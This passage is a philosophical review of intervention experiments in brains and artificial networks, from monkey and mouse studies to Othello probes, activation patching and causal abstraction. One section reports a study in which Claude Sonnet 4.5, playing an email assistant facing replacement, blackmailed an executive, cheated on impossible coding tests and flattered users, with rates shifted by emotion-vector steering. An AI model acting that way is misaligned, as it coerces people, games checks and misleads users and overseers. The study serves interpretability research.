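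Experimenters have also targeted patterns of activity across many cells. In 2024, Amit Vinograd and colleagues studied cells in the mouse hypothalamus whose joint activity moves along a line during aggressive encounters and stays at the point it has reached. When they stimulated cells that contribute to this line, the activity moved along it and stayed at the new point, but when they pushed the activity off the line, it soon returned. Burnston wanted to count directions in a population's activity as vehicles if they have different effects on the system. Here, the system responded differently to one direction than to others, regardless of how the researchers labelled them.

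### Decision cells that a monkey can do without

Cells in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region towards the back of the brain, seem to track a monkey's decision as the monkey makes it. While the monkey watches moving dots, the cells' firing gradually rises or falls, as if adding up evidence, and predicts which way the monkey will look. Passing current through LIP can bias the monkey's choice and change how long it takes to choose.

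In 2016, Leor Katz and colleagues used a drug to silence either LIP or MT in monkeys judging which way dots were moving. MT cells were only weakly correlated with the monkeys' choices, but silencing MT badly impaired their judgement. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their judgement, even though its cells were strongly correlated with the choices. The drug had clearly worked in LIP, because it influenced where the monkeys looked when they were free to choose between targets. A decoder would therefore have been misleading about which area the monkeys depended on.

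The result did not settle whether LIP contributes to the decision. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs that other areas were compensating, and found that the lack of effect was stable over trials and sessions. But in 2022, Danique Jeurissen and colleagues silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys and found clear biases in their decisions. The biases faded within a session and weakened from one session to the next, even though the cells were still silent, apparently because other areas had taken over. Averaging over a long session, or starting with monkeys that had already adapted, might therefore have hidden the effect.

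Suppose that either of two areas, A and B, is enough to produce a decision. Silencing one changes nothing while the other is working, but silencing both abolishes the decision. On Woodward's account, A is still a cause, because changing A affects the decision when B is silent. So if silencing a single area has no effect, that is weak evidence that the area does nothing, though it is good evidence that the animal can make the decision without it.

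### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention that changes behaviour can also mislead researchers about the function of the part they changed. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A part of a system is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, such as storing a plan or comparing two signals. For example, a power cable is causally relevant to what a computer calculates, but its causal role is to supply power.

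Timothy Otchy and colleagues published an experiment on zebra finches in 2015. When they briefly silenced a brain region called Nif, the birds' song broke down at once. When they permanently destroyed the same region, the song also deteriorated, but it recovered within days. Suddenly silencing Nif disrupted activity in HVC, the next region in the song pathway. After a permanent lesion, HVC activity returned to normal, and so did the song. Nif was causally relevant to the song, but the instructions for singing were probably elsewhere, since destroying them should have done lasting harm.

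The same doubt applies to Robinson's mice, since driving 15 cells also changed the activity of many others. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting when and where an intervention should have an effect, and which later quantities should change or stay the same. Robinson's experiment partly meets this standard. If reward-zone cells signal to the rest of the brain that the mouse has arrived, driving them should cause immediate licking. If start-zone cells signal that the mouse has barely set off, driving them should cause it to overshoot later. Both effects occurred, and an explanation based on general excitement would not have predicted these differences.

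Even when researchers know what each part does, they may not know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues on mice that had to remember, through a short delay, which way to move. Cells in a motor area on both sides of the brain were active during the delay, and their activity predicted the movement. Each side might hold the plan alone, the two might hold separate copies, or each might need the other.

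When the experimenters silenced one side for part of the delay, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the correct pattern afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. The intact side could therefore restore the plan to the silenced one. Li and colleagues also cut the connections between the two sides, and each could still maintain the activity on its own. An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the activity there was unimportant.

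### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Some philosophers think experiments like these should settle whether representations exist. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neuroscientists "routinely observe and manipulate neural representations" and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. For them, a sensory state S represents that P if the system producing S has the function of making S carry information that P, and S can guide the animal's behaviour with respect to P. A motor state represents that P if the system has the function of producing the state in order to bring P about.

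Thomson and Piccinini turn this into laboratory tests. A sensory signal must carry information about something outside the system, a range of similar signals must map onto a range of similar external states, and the system must use the signals to guide behaviour. The corresponding tests for motor signals concern future states of the body or its surroundings, which the signals must bring about. MT cells meet the second sensory test because they respond to different directions in an orderly way, and Salzman's experiment shows that they meet the third, because stimulating them changes what the monkey does. Thomson and Piccinini leave out the representation of space, but Robinson's place cells seem to pass as well.

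The evidence for motor representations in *Neural Representations Observed* includes an experiment in which surgeons removed tissue from the arm area of monkeys' motor cortex. The more white matter they removed, the worse the monkeys became at reaching for food and grasping it. But the paper acknowledges in a note that damage to the motor cortex often has only brief or subtle effects, and sometimes impairs the learning of movements but not their performance. This seems to be another case in which it is easier to show that a brain area is relevant to a behaviour than to show what role it plays.

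Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, replies that neuroscientists observe only neural activity. To call the activity a representation, they have to apply a theory of what representations are, and Thomson and Piccinini's tests are such a theory. Similarly, someone who sees puddles can infer that it has rained without having seen the rain. Drayson does not deny that the inference may be good, but argues that it does not advance the debate, since both sides are still asking which theory best explains the data.

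Manipulating neurons, like observing them, does not by itself show that they represent anything. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that physicists had reason to believe in electrons once they could use them as tools, even if their theories about electrons turned out to be wrong. Bence Nanay has applied this argument to representations, using experiments in which people reach for objects that change size or position. Drayson replies that the experimenters manipulate the objects and only infer a change in the brain. Salzman's experiment avoids this objection, because the current acts on the cells directly. But someone who rejects representations can accept everything it shows, and say that the experimenters only changed the firing rate of neurons. Saying that they also changed what the monkey's brain represented requires a theory of content.

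Drayson seems right about this. Thomson and Piccinini's definition has to supply that theory, and it faces the same problem with the frog as other theories of function, because the frog's fibre guides behaviour with respect to both flies and small dark moving things.

### Facchin's dilemma

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, attacks a stronger claim, which Piccinini and others have defended elsewhere. On their view, cognitive neuroscience explains behaviour by describing mechanisms, and representations are working parts of those mechanisms. To give content a causal role, they rely on map-like representations, whose physical structure both resembles the world and does the work. Facchin takes over a standard list of four conditions for such a representation:

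1. Its structure is similar to that of its target.
2. The similarity guides the animal's actions, so that a better match makes success more likely.
3. It can do this when the target is not currently affecting it.
4. The animal can detect its errors.

Facchin argues that nothing neuroscientists have recorded meets these conditions. A single cell's firing has no obvious parts that could correspond to parts of the world. Cells in a brain map rarely correspond to only one thing each. Place cells, for example, also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events. A brain region's full set of possible responses may closely mirror a set of stimuli, but the region produces those responses one after another, so they can't be the parts of a single physical map.

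Facchin also questions whether the obvious similarities play any causal role. The touch area of a rat's brain is laid out roughly like the rat's body. Konstantin Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to this area in an arrangement that matched the layout in some rats but not in others. Rats with the mismatched arrangement learned more slowly but eventually did just as well.

If this is right, defenders of the mechanistic view have two options. They can still claim that cognitive neuroscience describes real mechanisms if they give up representations, or they can keep talking about representations as a convenient way to make sense of brain activity, without claiming that they are parts of a mechanism.

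The dilemma weakens *Neural Representations Observed* less than the title of Facchin's reply suggests. Thomson and Piccinini require only that a range of signals, which may occur at different times, map onto a range of external states, and Facchin accepts that such mappings exist. It is also unclear why every cell in a map must correspond to one place and nothing else. If later processing combines the firing of many cells, one cell's response to an odour may have little effect on the result. Robinson's mice behaved as if they were somewhere else when the laser activated cells that may well have had such mixed responses.

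But Robinson's experiment did not establish that similarity guides behaviour either, because activating a few cells is not the same as distorting the relations among them. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski proposed measuring how much worse an animal performs as its map becomes less accurate. The closest result in Robinson and colleagues' study is an after-effect of the stimulation. Stimulating place cells changed where many other cells fired, and the cluster of place cells near the reward zone shifted towards the middle of the track. The further the cluster moved in a session, the less the mouse licked in the reward zone afterwards. This relationship accounted for only 12% of the variation between sessions, and the researchers did not control how far the cluster moved, so the result is correlational and does not provide the experimental test that the theory needs.

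### A pragmatist's reading of the place-cell result

Pragmatists can accept all of Robinson's findings. The experiment meets both of Rosa Cao's conditions, since the researchers could find the same cells again, and stimulating them biased the mice's behaviour as predicted. Drayson adds that, for Cao, activity is more usable as a representation the more closely changes in it match changes in the content expressed in behaviour. The fly's compass meets that standard better than the mouse's place cells, because experimenters moved the compass activity along a scale and the fly's turns followed.

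On Egan's view, the causal explanation is that certain cells usually fire at certain points on the track, their firing influences licking and running, and the laser made them fire somewhere else. "The mouse thought it was in the reward zone" is a gloss that makes this explanation easy to follow. Richmond would say that the researchers used the track as a model of the mouse's brain when they calculated the figure of 239 centimetres, and the overshoots suggest that the model is fairly good.

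A realist will answer that the model works because the cells represent positions. The mice's behaviour gives this some support, because the effect of the stimulation depended on where the cells normally fire, not just on how many fired. But Egan's causal theory already includes the correlation between each cell and its position, and that correlation is enough to predict the same behaviour.

People can say what changes when their brains are stimulated. In 2012, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-responsive sites in the brain of a man who had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. He reported that the face of the person in front of him changed while everything else stayed the same. This is good evidence that activity at those sites affects how faces look to him. But he was describing his experience as a whole, which depends on much more than the stimulated cells, so his report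 doesn't establish what those cells represent.

Further interventions could narrow the choice for the mice. The activity of the reward-zone cells might mean "I am 170 centimetres along the track", "sugar water is available here", or "stop and lick". Researchers could move the reward to the start of the track, wait until the mice had learned this, and then stimulate only those cells that still fired at 170 centimetres. If the mice kept licking, "stop and lick" would look like the best description. If they ran on, or turned their attention to finding the new reward zone, a description in terms of position would look better. Researchers could then move the pictures on the wall to test whether the position is a distance from the start or the place beside a particular picture.

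## Interventions in artificial networks

Robinson's laser probably reached some cells the researchers had not chosen. In an artificial network, an experimenter can set any activation to an exact value, leave the others alone, and rerun the same input as often as necessary. This makes it much easier to test whether an internal state is a cause, but no easier to say what the state represents.

### Ablation, interchange and steering

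Ablation removes what one part of a network contributes. The experimenter sets the part's activations to zero, to their average, or to values from an unrelated text, and measures how much worse the network's answer becomes.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces some of a network's activations on one input with the values they take on a second input. The experimenter chooses a second input that differs from the first in one respect, and checks whether the network now gives the answer that fits the second input.

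Steering adds a direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength. The experimenter measures how the network's behaviour changes as α rises or falls.

Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "The capital of France is":

| Intervention | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
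| Ablation | Sets a group of activations to their average over many texts | How far the score for "Paris" falls |
| Interchange | Replaces the same group with its values for "The capital of Poland is" | Whether the model now answers "Warsaw" |
| Steering | Adds a "Poland" direction to the activations | How the chance of "Warsaw" varies with the strength |

If the score for "Paris" falls after ablation, the group is causally relevant, but its role might be to help the model write any word at all. An interchange that produces "Warsaw" is more informative, because general damage is unlikely to produce that particular answer. Steering shows how an effect grows with the strength of the intervention, but the experimenter may add more than the network ever produces by itself.

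### A network that predicts Othello moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs to their own colour, and every move must trap at least one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same general type as a language model to predict legal moves. It received 20 million games as lists of squares, such as "C5, D6", with no board and no rules.

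The network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games could not explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues next trained probes to decode whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself compute the board. This is less likely because Li and colleagues found that the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on a network with random settings.

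Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's ten highest-ranked moves, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network had never been trained on games leading to those boards, so it must have been applying something like the rules to the edited board.

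Editing one layer was usually not enough. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc because it could still draw on activations from earlier moves, so the researchers repeated the edit in each later layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the network to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from, so one layer may be enough to read the board, but controlling it requires edits in several.

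### "Black" or "mine"?

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they had been trained to classify discs as "black" or "white". The researchers relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

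The difference comes from the alternation of turns. A black disc that stays where it is counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. If a direction in the activations stands for "mine", the disc's position along it switches from high to low and back again, so a linear probe for "black" can do no better than guess. About 53% of squares are empty on average. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score

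0.53 + 0.47/2 ≈ 0.77

which is close to what the black-and-white probes achieved.

Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of the board by adding directions to its activations. Adding the "mine" direction for a square made the network predict moves as if the disc there belonged to the current player, with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction made it predict moves as if the square were empty, with an average of 0.02 errors. The baseline was about 2.7 errors in both cases.

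The evidence here favours one label over another, which the frog experiments could not do. "Black" and "mine" fit equally well on any single turn. But the same direction changes a disc to black on one turn and to white on the next, which fits "mine" but not "black".

The network's board representation explains only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the right moves at an earlier layer than the first where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, so the network seems to use more than one method.

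### What later Othello studies added

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers found the same kind of board in networks of different designs, including one with a single layer. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, a player removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Directions found with one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. In another variant, the researchers scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated until they rotated one set, after which the similarity was 0.98 (random directions reached 0.68). This suggests that the directions concern positions on the board, not the names of moves.

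In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained networks a little further training on new tasks that depended on the Othello board, and looked at how the networks generalised. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A network trained to output the board itself often got some discs wrong, but in a way that left the legal moves unchanged.

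A rival label for what the original network represents is therefore "enough of the board to work out the legal moves". Li and colleagues' results fit this label too, since they scored their edits by the legal moves. But Vafa and colleagues studied what networks learn next, and a network may contain a full board that further training does not exploit. An experimenter could test this by editing a disc that does not affect the current legal moves but will matter two turns later, and then continuing the game. If the later predictions followed the edit, the network would be representing more than it needed for the current move. The experimenter would also have to edit the activations from earlier turns, since the network computes each new board from the full list of moves.

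*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the edits confirm that the board representations play a causal role. This is right about the vehicle, the internal state that carries the content, but the case that the content is "mine" rests on how the effects of the edits change from turn to turn.

### Extracting emotion vectors from Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Othello researchers could check every label against the rules of the game, but no such standard exists for these emotion labels.

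They started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions told the model to convey the emotion without using the word or any direct synonym. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, leaving out the first 49 tokens, where the emotion might not yet be clear. An emotion's vector was

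v = average for stories about that emotion − average across all emotions

A vector made this way can also pick up differences between the stories other than emotion. If the stories about desperation contained more dialogue, part of the "desperate" vector would represent dialogue. To reduce this problem, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the main directions in which they varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. The main findings also held without this step.

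In a large collection of other documents, the vectors were most active on passages that expressed or implied the matching emotion. The researchers also tested prompts that described an emotional situation without naming the emotion. In one prompt, the user had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" vector was active just before the model replied.

The most informative prompts differed only in the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. In both, the user said that they felt great after taking it and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The emotional vocabulary and the user's cheerful mood were the same in both prompts, so neither explains the difference. But a label such as "dangerous" would also fit the vector, because the higher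 dose is more dangerous.

### Steering the model's preferences

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect which activities the model chooses. They listed 64 activities, such as "format data into tables and spreadsheets", and asked the model to choose one from every pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the 4,032 answers to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players.

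They also measured how active each vector was when the model read about an activity. The correlation with the Elo scores was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". These correlations could reflect a common cause, so the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

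On the usual Elo scale, an activity that leads another by d points should win a proportion of choices equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If the model had chosen each of two activities half the time before steering, a gain of 212 points for the steered activity would raise its share to 77%, and a loss of 303 points would lower it from 50% to 15%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector's activity had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more steering with that vector changed those preferences, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlations measured before steering could therefore have predicted most of the causal results. However, the researchers steered in several layers with vectors half as large as the model's typical activations, which may be more than the model produces in ordinary use.

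### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the study's best-known experiment, the model played Alex, an AI email assistant at a company. From the emails, it learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

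In a second set of experiments, the model had to write code for tests that were impossible to pass without cheating. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than any honest method could. The model could admit failure or cheat. Because the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, one way to cheat was to write a program that checked only the first ten numbers and then used a formula for the rest.

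The rates of bad behaviour under steering were:

| Behaviour | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (strength 0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task (strength 0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cheating on seven tasks (strength 0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

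These steering strengths are much lower than in the preference experiment, at 5% or 10% of the size of a typical activation.

Steering changed more than the tone of the model's writing. With "desperate" added, the model could cheat on the list task while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical. With "calm" subtracted, it cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

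The last set of experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model suggested that the user was remembering the correct predictions and forgetting the wrong ones. With "loving" added, it called the paintings a gift. Adding "happy" or "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of the three made it harsher. Adding "calm" therefore reduced blackmail but increased sycophancy, so it doesn't improve behaviour in general.

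### Limits of the emotion study

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the study does not show whether a language model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour, modelled on human emotion, that the vectors help produce. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly takes the evidence to concern emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

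They also found no lasting emotional state, like the sadness a person still feels after bad news while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors track whichever emotion matters for the text that the model is processing or about to write, whether it belongs to the user, to Claude or to a character in a story. The researchers trained a separate probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it. It did well on test dialogues like those it was trained on, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The model may still keep track of a character's emotions by attending to earlier parts of the conversation when they are needed.

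Later studies of other models included random changes of the same size as a control. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found that steering a model with an emotion vector taken from images made it more likely to report that emotion, while random vectors of equal size did not.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points more in one model, and 1.1 more in the other, than after random removals that changed the activations by the same amount. For film reviews, the extra losses were about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. A probe using only those eight directions could tell positive from negative tweets about 90%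 of the time, so the directions carry a lot of information that the models hardly need for this task. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established "a uniquely emotional mechanism". Their results are a reason to repeat the blackmail experiment with matched random vectors, though they do not contradict it, since it involved a much larger model and a different behaviour.

### Networks that compensate for damage

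When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may make up for the loss, a problem that also affected the experiments on monkeys' decision cells. Researchers first noticed this in language models when they studied how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier words, supply the answer "Mary", but when researchers ablated those heads, others took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that whole layers could compensate for one another, and named the effect after the monster that grows new heads.

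Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They first calculated how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word, then ablated the head and measured how much the score fell. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score rose after ablation.

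Part of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before a model produces its scores, it divides its activations by a number that reflects their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If the correct word had a score of 10 and the remaining activations grow by 2%, then removing a head that adds 0.5 changes the score by

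0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31

instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that single ablations can be badly misleading. Eight known backup heads in GPT-2 came near the bottom when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, but near the top when ranked by how much more each mattered after the main heads were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that networks also compensate when their parameters are stored less precisely to save memory, so compensation is not specific to ablation.

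*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the word "repair", arguing that the parts responsible are often counterweights that already opposed the ablated part in the intact network. Suppose head A adds 2 to a score and head B always subtracts half of whatever A adds, so together they add 1. Removing A also leaves B with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2. B seems to have repaired half the damage, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

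This seems more plausible for networks than for brains. A monkey's brain can adjust during a session, but a trained network's settings do not change during the experiment, so any compensation must come from rules it already follows.

### Pathways the network does not normally use

Interventions can also make part of a network seem more important than it is. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion", in which changing activity along a direction has the expected effect, but through a route the network does not normally use.

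A network with two activations, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose a is 1 when a sentence is about France and −1 when it is about Poland, but later layers don't use it. Suppose also that b is always 0, but changing it would change the output. The activations (a, b) are then (1, 0) for France and (−1, 0) for Poland.

An experimenter runs the network on the Poland sentence and replaces its position along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the position from the France sentence. The activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, and the experimenter concludes that the diagonal direction represents the country. But b never varies with the country in normal use, and replacing both activations with those from the France sentence, (1, 0), would have left the output unchanged.

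Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in the task with Mary and John and in the recall of facts. In a reply the same year, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covers some good explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its interventions. The two sides disagree about how common the problem is, but the example above shows that it is possible.

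More recent work checks whether an intervention keeps activations within their normal range. In 2025, Satchel Grant and colleagues showed that common interventions often push activations outside that range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate hidden pathways. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats each ablation as a dose that may be too large, and compares setting a part to zero with setting it to its average. Steering strength matters for the same reason, as illustrated by Hewitt's direction, which had four different effects.

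The emotion study partly answers this objection. Without any steering, the "desperate" vector was more active on the versions of the blackmail scenario that most often led to blackmail. But there were only six versions, and they may have differed in other ways. An interchange would be a better check. Researchers could take a version that often leads to blackmail and replace only its position along the "desperate" vector with the position from a version that rarely does. If blackmail became less common, the vector would be contributing to the behaviour at strengths that the model produces by itself.

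### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to look for where language models store facts. They scrambled the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer produced the right location. Then they restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer recovered the answer. The middle layers had the strongest effect. On the assumption that a fact is best changed where it is stored, the researchers edited the network's weights there, and could make a model write as if the tower were in Rome.

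In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a network helps with editing it. For each fact, they compared how strongly restoring a layer's activity brought the answer back with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often succeeded in layers where restoring the activity had little effect.

A successful edit to a network shows that a change at that point can control the answer, but it does not show where the answer normally comes from. Similarly, a company that prints the wrong address on its letters could fix them by correcting its database, its letter template or the envelopes, and none of these corrections would show where the address had been stored.

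Recent findings make it look even less likely that a fact is stored in a single location. Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that facts are usually spread over many neurons, and changing the model's representation of the Othello board required edits in several layers. Searching for where a fact is stored may still be useful, but its success has to be judged by something other than whether an edit at that location works.

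### Is "desperation" the right label?

Steering gives good evidence that the "desperate" vector is a cause of the model's behaviour, regardless of what the vector is called. The researchers obtained the vector from stories unrelated to blackmail or programming, then set its strength themselves. The model's behaviour changed in opposite directions when they added and subtracted the vector.

The vector's name comes from the stories, but people in desperate stories are also often running out of time, have already failed, or stand to lose everything. The cleaning step would not remove these features, because it removed only what varied in neutral conversations, where they are rare. In the study's examples, the vector favoured the word "urgent" as well as "desperate", and it became active when the model detected that it had used much of its text allowance. "Urgency" fits both observations and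 the blackmail scenario, in which the model had only minutes to act.

The vector's effects might also come from something broader, such as how pleasant or intense an emotion is. These are roughly the two main dimensions along which the 171 vectors differ, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) also found that a few dimensions organise emotions in language models. Unpleasantness alone would not explain the results, since the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Unpleasantness combined with intensity might, although strong anger had a different effect.

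Researchers could separate desperation from urgency in the same way as from failure, with stories that fit one label but not the other. One story could describe a prisoner who has no deadline but has desperately begged for release every year for twenty years, and another a cook happily racing the clock in a game show. If the vector were active for the prisoner and not for the cook, that would favour the label "desperation".

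The labels should also predict different behaviour. Researchers could use the new stories to make one vector for desperation alone and another for urgency alone, and steer with each of them, with the original vector, and with random vectors of the same size:

| New task | If the original vector represents desperation | If it represents urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a sale with no time limit, after many failed attempts | The model accepts much worse terms | Little change |
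| Proofread an unimportant list, with no time limit mentioned | Little change | The model checks less and finishes sooner |

The researchers should fix their predictions beforehand and keep the steering within the model's normal range. If the original vector affected both tasks, it would probably be a mixture. The researchers could then remove one of the two new directions from it and measure how much of each effect disappeared.

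Even if the evidence clearly favoured "desperation" as a vector's content, some rival readings would remain. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the vectors track the emotion most relevant to predicting upcoming text. The content could therefore be "this character is desperate" or "the next sentence will be one that a desperate person would write". Neander's focus on what triggers a state seems to favour the first reading, while Millikan's focus on how the state is used may favour the second, because training rewards a language model for predicting text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, lists "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the field's open problems. One way to test the two readings could be a story in which a desperate character is about to speak with perfect composure. If the vector stayed active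 while the character spoke, that would support the first reading, but the study did not find a lasting emotional state, which suggests that the vector often would not stay active.

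## Mathematical results on what an intervention can show

Before an interchange intervention, researchers have to decide which activations correspond to which variable. In the Othello network, they relied on directions that a probe had found. With a different correspondence, the same network might have seemed to work differently. Philosophers met an extreme form of this problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. Computer scientists have since proved theorems about the version for neural networks.

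### Can a rock add?

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that an object runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a rock warms from 10°C to 11°C in the sun. If we pair 10°C with "the inputs are 2 and 3" and 11°C with "the output is 5", the rock has added two numbers. With another pairing, it has multiplied them. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because, by such a loose standard, it would be trivial to say that a brain runs a particular program.

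David Chalmers replied that the pairing has to preserve causal structure. Each part of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the object, and these parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. In an adding machine, some part holds the first number, and changing it from 2 to 3 changes the output from 5 to 6, but the rock has no such part.

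Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this requirement precise with the theory of causal abstraction. Let L be a detailed system, such as a network, and H a simple algorithm. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

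τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate them, researchers also require each variable to have its own group of activations, with no overlap between groups. An alignment map specifies these groups and how to read a variable's value from each.

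### A network that compares two pairs

The example that Geiger and colleagues work through comes from a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The participant sees two pairs of pictures, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm for this has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three further variables:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and 0 otherwise

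C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

The network has four inputs, two layers of four activations, and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

Under the alignment map, B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y = 0. The activations k₁ to k₄ correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

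On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer should be "no". For an interchange intervention, we run the network on this input again but replace h₃ and h₄ with the values they take on (0, 0, 0, 1), where the second pair differs. In the algorithm, this corresponds to setting B₂ to 0.

| | No intervention | h₃ and h₄ replaced |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ to h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
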